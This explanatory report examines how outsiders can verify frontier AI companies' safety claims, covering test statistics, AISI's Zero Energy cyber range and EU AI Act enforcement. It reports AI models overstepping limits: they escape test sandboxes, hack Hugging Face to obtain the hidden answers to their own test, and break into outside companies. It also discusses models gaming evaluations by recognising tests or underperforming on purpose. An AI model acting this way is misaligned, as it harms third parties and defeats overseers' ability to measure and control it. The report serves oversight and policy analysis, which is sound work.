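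OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cyber test compromised another company's systems. It bases this on tests it ran after the incident. An outsider could check the claim by replaying the agents' actions against those safeguards, provided that OpenAI had kept a record of the actions and a copy of the safeguards.

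A claim about company practice often has a yes-or-no answer, but the evidence is usually inside the company. OpenAI says it paused "certain frontier training" for two weeks after the incident and restarted a large training run on 28 August. No test of the finished model could confirm this. An auditor would need to see the computing logs, perhaps interview staff, and ask which training continued.

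Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder still. A tester can refute the claim by eliciting the ability once, but failing to elicit it may only mean that the tester used the wrong approach. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical, which implies that the model can't do what the Critical definition describes, but nobody can try every way of getting it to do so.

Judgements are the hardest claims to verify. OpenAI's main conclusion in *Path to Astra* was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". An outsider can check how often the safeguards fail, how much damage a failure could cause, and whether the conclusion follows from the company's own criteria. But "sufficiently" also expresses a decision about how much risk other people should bear. Two assessors could agree that a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a major attack and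 still disagree about releasing it, and further testing would not settle their disagreement.

### What a clean record can show

Many safety claims rest on a test in which nothing went wrong. Statistics can show how much such a test proves. Suppose an evaluator sends a model *n* harmful requests and the model's safeguards block all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce the same result less than 5% of the time.

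The upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
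| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

After 300 clean trials, the evaluator still can't rule out a failure rate of 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But if it were 1% and the public sent the model a million such requests, about 10,000 would get through. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean trials. For rare but catastrophic failures, testing alone can't provide that assurance, and the company needs other arguments, such as evidence that a second safeguard would catch what the first one missed.

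OpenAI's "honeypot" tests illustrate the difference between reducing a behavior and eliminating it. After the Hugging Face incident, the company gave models very hard tasks along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Ten tests would be enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference, because a model that attempted attacks at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would have only about a 1 in 3,700 chance of making no attempt in ten tests.

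OpenAI's text does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot judge how close GPT-6 Astra's true rate is to zero. Fifty clean tests would leave an upper bound of about 6%, and a thousand would leave one of about 0.3%.

### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three can greatly overstate the evidence if the trials resemble one another. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 prompts, each repeated ten times. If the result depends entirely on the prompt, the evaluator has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

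Attackers cause a worse problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. ISED points out that someone misusing a model may ask for the same thing in hundreds of different ways. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, since they learn from each refusal and share whatever works. Once they find a reliable jailbreak, the failure rate for that prompt may be close to 100%, even if the average over the evaluator's prompts was tiny. The time skilled people needed to break a safeguard is often more useful to know than the share of prompts it blocked.

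The evaluator's sample may also leave out whole groups of users. AISI and its partners warn that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so 300 English trials without a failure do not establish an upper bound on the failure rate in Swahili.

Tests of ability have a similar weakness. If an evaluator gives the model too little time or poor tools, every trial shares that handicap, and 300 failures may be little more informative than one. According to Thesis9, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

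The rule of three also assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 30 of 300 clean trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is about 10%. If the model recognises every test, more trials don't help. Evaluators rarely know what share a model recognises. They can read the reasoning it writes before acting, but it may recognise a test without writing that down.

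GPT-6 Astra's clean record on the honeypots is ambiguous, because a model would leave the bait alone if it respected limits, but also if it recognized the bait as a test. Evaluation awareness could also hide a dangerous ability if a model deliberately did badly on the test. Evaluation awareness is much less of a problem when a model succeeds, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew the network was simulated.

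### Reviewing, repeating and testing differently

Outsiders can check a company's claim by reviewing its work, repeating its test or running a test of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes all three in its report on third-party assessments. The report mainly covers what the forum's member companies do or are considering, and it leaves them to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply those outsiders should look. It is still useful, partly because it explains what each kind of check can miss.

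A reviewer examines the company's methods and reasoning without running the test again. The reviewer might ask, for example, whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A broader review also examines the argument that leads from the results to the final decision. The forum lists common mistakes to look for, such as selective use of data and "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence". METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey found faults that rerunning a model test would not have exposed. But a reviewer who only reads documents learns how the company designed its safeguards, which may differ from how they work in practice.

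Repeating the test can catch errors in the code, biased scoring and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt, but it won't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Because a full repeat is expensive, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. They may need nearly the same version of the model, along with the original prompts and scoring rules, and the forum concedes that this is often hard to arrange. Models also vary from run to run, so a repeat only needs to agree with the original within the margin of error.

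An outsider who designs a different test avoids inheriting the company's mistakes. If two tests with different methods produce the same result, a single flaw is less likely to explain both. Conflicting results are harder to interpret. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI reported in its own assessment that the model had compromised a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both may be right, because they may have tested different targets and meant different things by "hardened".

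The forum also counts it as third-party assessment when outsiders supply expertise or extra staff for a company's own testing. This can improve the tests, but the forum acknowledges that it is less about evaluating safety claims. A company that says it "worked with external experts" may mean only that outsiders helped with its own tests.

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

In late 2026 AISI, a government body, ran its own test on OpenAI's most capable models, and the results bear directly on a rating that OpenAI had given them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its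 security design. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but planted none in this one, so the models had to find their own way through.

AISI tested three models with their cyber safeguards off and without internet access. It gave them an objective, control of the systems in the company's research domain, and no instructions on how to achieve it. The results, as reported by Thesis9 and by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, were as follows:

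| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%, by the same calculation as for clean records and assuming that the runs were independent. The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for a claim that the model *can* do something.

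The test could easily have had the opposite result. The actual result surprised the people who built the test, which makes it better evidence than one they had arranged to get. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and Constantin reports that its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model can reach that level in either of two ways, and AISI needed to examine only the second, which is to carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had already defined the level and had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September. It published the rating for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing that model, so OpenAI may already have known the outcome.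 The agreement between AISI and OpenAI is therefore somewhat less impressive for the newer model, although AISI's evidence does not depend on OpenAI's rating.

The setup error weakens this support a little. A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they didn't have to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could have got in from outside, and getting in is arguably part of an attack "from start to finish". AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. OpenAI's rating doesn't depend on this result alone, since OpenAI had its own evidence from the browser and the operating system.

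Like AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no active defenders, human or AI, although it did have automated protection. The result therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access in a company with an alert security team. Citing AISI's technical report, Zorz lists other differences from real networks. The range was small, with no cloud services or real users. One built-in Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is hard to say whether a real company would be easier or harder to attack.

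Despite these limits, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve it. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters at least as much for misuse.

AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team warns in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. AISI confirmed OpenAI's claim that the models are capable of serious attacks. The most important limit of the testing is that it did not cover OpenAI's claim that the safeguards make the models safe enough to release. To check that claim, evaluators would have to attack the released version with its safeguards on, and report how long they tried and how often they got through.

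## Who judges compliance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some safety claims into legal duties. The provider first judges whether it has met them, and the European Commission makes the final judgment, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. Outside experts can advise the Commission or test models on its behalf, but the Act doesn't clearly require any of them to examine a model before its release.

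The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not investigate providers, order changes or impose fines, as Tech Policy Press reported. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026. Those powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

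### What the provider decides

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

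Each of these duties starts with a judgement by the provider. Its own staff choose the evaluations, decide how much risk is left after mitigation, and decide whether an event was serious enough to report. The AI Office learns of those judgements from documents the provider writes.

The provider also chooses how to show that it complies. It can follow the Code of Practice, which the AI Office helps draw up under Article 56. It can follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives providers who meet it a presumption of conformity, so the authorities assume they comply unless there is evidence against it. Or it can use other adequate means, the only route with a built-in Commission assessment. Even then, the Act doesn't require the provider to wait for the assessment to finish before release.

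### Whether the Act requires an outside evaluator

Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't specify who must carry them out. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions "internal or independent external testing" and adds "as appropriate". The annex on technical documentation requires a description of "internal and/or external adversarial testing". A provider that tested its model only with its own staff could cite both passages to argue that it complied.

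The rest of the Act supports this reading. For certain high-risk AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces, the Act requires a check by an accredited outside organisation, called a notified body, before the system goes on sale. The legislators therefore knew how to require an outside check, but they didn't require one in Article 55.

The Act does not explicitly require a provider to hire an external evaluator, but a provider can't rely entirely on that. If outside testing becomes normal practice among leading companies, the Commission could argue that an evaluation without it no longer reflects the state of the art. The Code of Practice also has its own rules on external evaluators.

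### From a request to a fine

The Commission's powers over these providers are spread across several articles.

| Article | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Scientific panel | Alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk |
| 91 | Commission | Demand documents and other information |
| 92 | AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Evaluate the model |
| 93 | Commission | Request measures, including withdrawal from the market |
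| 101 | Commission | Fine the provider |

The scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the office a "qualified alert". An alert needs a simple majority and must give reasons and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. After an alert, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model or request measures. The panel can also ask for information from a provider if at least a third of its members (20 of the current 60) agree.

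*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel, without having to show that the information was insufficient. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

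Whether the Commission tests a model also affects what it can demand of the provider. Under Article 93, it can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Without an evaluation, it would have to rely on its other powers, such as restricting the model's sale or accepting commitments the provider offers.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a requested measure, but it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. An honest mistake about a model's safety may therefore go unpunished, and to prove negligence the Commission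 would have to show what a careful provider would have done.

The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine, so it too might seem to be judging in its own cause. The Act has safeguards of the kind Vermeule calls substitute protections. The provider can see and answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel the fine or change the amount.

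### Detailed rules for testing a model

Article 92 leaves the practical arrangements to a further regulation, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026 and which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On paper, the regulation gives the Commission more access than most outside evaluators have had. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The request can include every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

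The Commission can specify how fast the provider's connection must respond and how much work it must handle. A slow connection could limit how many attempts the evaluators can make. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the provider might work out which questions the evaluators were asking and train the model to answer them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. Before doing so, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the past 12 months. The rules don't list which of these ties automatically disqualify an expert. Providers can object to an appointment, but they can't choose the expert.

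Under the same regulation, the Commission moves towards a fine by opening proceedings and sending the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model before it opens proceedings. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. The Commission normally has five years from the provider's conduct to impose a fine, but its investigative steps restart that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court.

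### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. A summary of a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), gives 29 August, which can't be right because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The commentary itself gives 29 August as the day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests.

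Reports also differ on which companies received which questions. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Euractiv says the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and sent questions about security and safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Mätzler likewise reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. These reports therefore do not show that the Commission opened 30 safety inquiries.

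The Commission's safety questions covered how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission asked about external evaluation in its first round of questions, although the Act doesn't plainly require it.

A request for information doesn't mean the Commission has found anything wrong. Euractiv explains that companies must answer a formal request. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

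### Where else the Commission gets its information

Officials who can demand any document still need to know which ones to ask for, so the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on another company's model), as Mätzler reports. Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking safety claims, since employees may know of a failed test or an ignored warning that the published report leaves out. Boeing's engineers, for example, knew of such problems with the 737 MAX.

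Downstream providers use a model heavily and may notice that it behaves differently from its documentation. The Act also gives them the right to lodge a complaint. If the Commission opens proceedings because of such a complaint, it must let the complainant give its views before dropping the case.

The scientific panel began work in June 2026. Its 60 members serve renewable two-year terms, and most of them work at universities. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who led the writing of the 2020 and 2026 proposals on verifiable claims and auditing. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

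On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At the second regular meeting, on 23 November, members discussed priorities, including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The Commission's accounts of the two meetings don't mention a qualified alert. So far the panel seems to have influenced enforcement mainly by improving the AI Office's questions to providers.

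### The incidents and the planned investigations

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed their models' escapes from test environments that summer. The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The hack targeted the hidden answers to the models' own test. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

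According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission says it asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Asking about every case could reveal incidents that the companies had not made public. The companies would still supply the answers, but they could now be fined for leaving something out.

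On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced proceedings against either company or found that either had broken the law.

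Google has had the same problem as OpenAI and Anthropic. On 18 September, it disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had guessed login details that it treated as part of the test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

### Does the research exemption apply?

All these incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts some research and testing. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they are marketed. Constantin reports that lawyers think these provisions put the companies' testing outside the Commission's authority.

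Huxiu's commentary argues that the AI Act would not cover an escape by an unreleased model, however much damage it caused. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who place such a model on the market by supplying it in the EU for the first time. A model still in internal testing has not been placed on the market, so on this reading its developer doesn't yet have to evaluate it, secure it or report incidents.

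Two articles of the Act suggest a wider reading. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk, and the company can learn this before training ends. Neither provision fits well with a law that applies only from release. Defenders of the exemption can answer that a company may have to assess risks from development once it sells the model, without having owed any duty during development.

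The exemption may also depend on which model escaped, because it covers work on a model only before it goes on the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the incident happened, it could hardly claim that the exemption covered Sol. It might reply that the version in the test, which had weaker safeguards, was a different model from the one its customers used. Whether the law applies at all could then depend on whether the two versions count as the same model, an ambiguity that also makes safety claims hard to check.

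Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions probably doesn't apply here, even though the models attacked real companies. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic meant to run a trial on the organisations that their models broke into.

The EU AI Act may apply even to a model that a company never sells, and Andrš (2026) warns against assuming otherwise in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Recital 97 gives this view some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. A company that used an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products might fail the first condition, and one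 whose model broke into other people's systems might fail the second.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. This suggests that OpenAI thought the duty to report might apply, but a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to. Herbosch, a law scholar and member of the scientific panel, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

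According to Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could therefore ask whether a company that already had models on the EU market had properly assessed the risks of developing more, without having to treat the escape itself as the offence. Huxiu's commentary alleges that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue, which, if true, would be relevant to that question.

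The wider reading seems stronger for a company that already sells a closely related model than for one that has never released anything. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Court adopted the narrow reading, the Commission would have to rely on what companies chose to disclose about their models at the stage when outsiders know least about them.

### Can the AI Office do more than read documents?

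Even where the law clearly applies, the Commission needs staff to enforce it. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe that the AI Office had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to follow all the leading developers, read their reports, answer complaints and prepare cases that may end up in court, while the companies they supervise can assign far more people to a single model.

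Good tests also take time to build. AISI, for example, spent five months working on Zero Energy. Running the range was cheap by comparison, since GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs would come to about $2,000 at the median cost. If the AI Office had to build something similar for every kind of systemic risk, the supply of skilled staff would limit it much more than computing costs would.

The Commission can add to its own capacity. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can hire outside experts or draw on the panel. Panel members are paid for tasks the AI Office requests, but most have other jobs, so the 60 members add less capacity than 60 full-time employees would. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission can require a provider to host the tests, so it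 doesn't need a data centre large enough to run every model. It would then depend on the provider's machines, which makes the rules against logging and technical obstruction more important.

Reading documents can also reveal more than the objection implies. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by examining the questions and corresponding with the company. An official who could demand the original answers could have investigated further. A legal duty to answer truthfully also makes a provider's statements more reliable than a voluntary report, if the Commission has some chance of discovering false statements. But only further testing can show whether a model can do something that the provider's testers missed.

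In the first four months, every enforcement step that the Commission publicly confirmed was a request for information. That supports the view that the AI Office mainly reads providers' documents, though four months is short and Article 92 puts information requests first when the aim is to check compliance. The replies from OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether the AI Office intends to go further. If it finds them insufficient, and the research exemption doesn't prevent it, it will have grounds to evaluate the models itself.

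## External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act doesn't plainly require an outside test before release, but the Code of Practice does. A provider that signs the Code's safety and security chapter commits to having independent evaluators test its models with systemic risk before it releases them. It can skip this if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The provider itself first decides whether either exception applies.

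The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rule on outside evaluators in Appendix 3.5. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the EU AI Act.

### When outsiders must test a model

Appendix 3.5 applies whenever a provider carries out a full risk assessment. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before placing the model on the market, and again if something substantially undermines its case for the model's safety, such as a serious incident or a jump in ability. Its most capable models generally need a fresh assessment every six months. The provider can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so a later assessment may not need new outside tests.

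While a model is in development, the provider can rely on lighter tests that don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. An outside evaluator may therefore not see the model until after months of internal testing. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems during internal testing in 2026.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider four risks: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must add any others it identifies. A provider that hires cyber specialists would still need somebody qualified to test for manipulation, although one evaluator with broad expertise could presumably cover several risks.

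The evaluators measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and how well its safeguards resist attack. They don't have to judge whether the provider's thresholds are sensible or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If they find that a jailbreak works in 5% of attempts, the provider could accept that finding, decide that 5% is low enough, and release the model. It must justify the decision to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the evaluators' agreement.

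### How the findings reach the AI Office

The provider sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. The report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators and explain why the provider chose those evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources they had, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release. The provider can instead arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had, which would help if they thought it was inadequate.

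The requirement covers only "available" reports, and Appendix 3.5 doesn't require evaluators to write their own. A confidentiality agreement could also keep an existing report out of the Model Report. In either case, the AI Office would depend on the provider's account of the results, though the provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks.

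The outsiders' reports can also reach the AI Office late. If the AI Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after the deadline, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the provider considers the risks acceptable and whether outsiders influenced the decision, but it needn't include the outsiders' reports. The AI Office might therefore not see those reports until three weeks after customers start using the model.

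The public learns less, because providers must publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it needn't mention outside evaluators.

### The exception for "similarly safe" models

A provider needs no outside evaluator for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must meet three conditions:

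1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its provider completed the full assessment, found the risks acceptable, and sent the AI Office a Model Report.
2. The provider relying on the exception knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

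The new model must then compare well with the reference model:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk.
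3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

The provider must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

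This exception is reasonable because companies often release smaller or slightly altered versions of models they have already tested, and examining each one thoroughly would take evaluators away from riskier models. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the model-hosting company's comments on the Code's third draft, praised the drafters for avoiding duplicated effort on derived models.

To use the exception, the provider itself compares its model with a reference model, and nobody outside has to confirm the comparison before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes the exception sound harder to meet than it is by describing it as covering a model that is "already proven comparably safe". A reference model from before July 2025 need never have had an outside evaluation either, so it may be that no outsider has tested either model.

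### A provider that judges its own new model

Suppose external evaluators test a provider's model A for cyber risk in spring. In autumn the provider finishes model B, which solves 64% of a 200-task benchmark, compared with 62% for A. The provider calls the gain minor and releases B as similarly safe.

The benchmark is too small to support this. If the two results are independent, B's true score could be anywhere from about 7 points lower than A's to 11 points higher. Narrowing that range to 2 points either way would take about 4,500 tasks, or fewer if the provider compared the models task by task. The Code's safety margin should stop a provider from treating a noisy result as proof that two models are equal. But the provider's own staff choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as "minor" or "negligible".

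A benchmark that both models pass easily would reveal even less. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, both succeeded in every completed run of AISI's hardest cyber range. But the newer model's runs cost less, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with it. A careful provider would treat that as a material increase in risk, but a less careful one could cite the equal scores to argue that the risk hadn't changed. OpenAI let AISI test the newer model before release, so it didn't misuse the exception in this case.

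The condition about known differences also gives providers an incentive to test less, because they will then know of fewer differences. A provider can't ignore an obvious warning, but an outsider checking this would have to find out what its staff had noticed.

Small gains could also add up. If B counts as similar to A, C as similar to B, and so on, with each model scoring three points above the last, the fifth new model would be 15 points above A without any further outside test. It is unclear whether the Code allows such a chain. A strict reader could argue that B can't be a reference model because its provider skipped part of the full assessment. The AI Office could settle this with guidance that requires providers to compare each new model with one that outsiders have tested.

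A wrong judgement here also weakens other checks that might have revealed the mistake. Once a provider considers a model similarly safe, it no longer has to give outside researchers access after release for that risk. It may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report, and if the judgement covers every identified risk, it can skip the six-monthly updates.

The AI Office is the main safeguard. The provider must explain in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions, and the Office can reject the explanation or investigate further. But this explanation, like the outsiders' reports, may come three weeks after release, so the provider can be the only judge of whether its model is similarly safe before release. Checking the explanation also takes skilled staff. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, in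 a statement carried in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. About 40 AI Office staff worked on AI safety in June 2026.

### When the provider finds no evaluator

A provider may also go without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint any who are adequately qualified. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It doesn't have to postpone the release, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it met these conditions.

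A search for external evaluators has to start well before the launch to be useful. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by an evaluation of the same length, would take eight weeks, not counting the time needed to agree on a contract.

The Code also requires providers to give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, but it doesn't set a fee. An evaluator might decline because the pay is too low or the contract too restrictive, and the provider could then report that it found no evaluator, even though a better offer would have secured one. The provider also judges whether candidates are qualified. Candidates need significant expertise in the risk, experience with evaluations, secure systems, and an agreement to protect any confidential information they need to see.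 These requirements are reasonable, but a provider could apply them so strictly that nobody qualified.

The AI Office could check a claim of a failed search more easily than a claim that two models are similar. It could ask for the published call and the correspondence, and then ask the candidates why they declined.

### Researchers, security reviewers and internal auditors

Three other parts of the Code are easily confused with Appendix 3.5.

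| Check | When | When a provider can go without outsiders | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Before release and at later full assessments | The model is similarly safe, or the search failed | AI Office |
| Researcher access (Measure 3.5) | After release | The model is similarly safe | The provider, and the public if researchers publish |
| Security review (Appendix 4.5) | Regularly, as appropriate | Internal expertise is adequate | AI Office, if a report is available |
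| Risk assurance (Measure 8.1) | No fixed time | External assurance isn't "appropriate" | The provider's board or a similar body |

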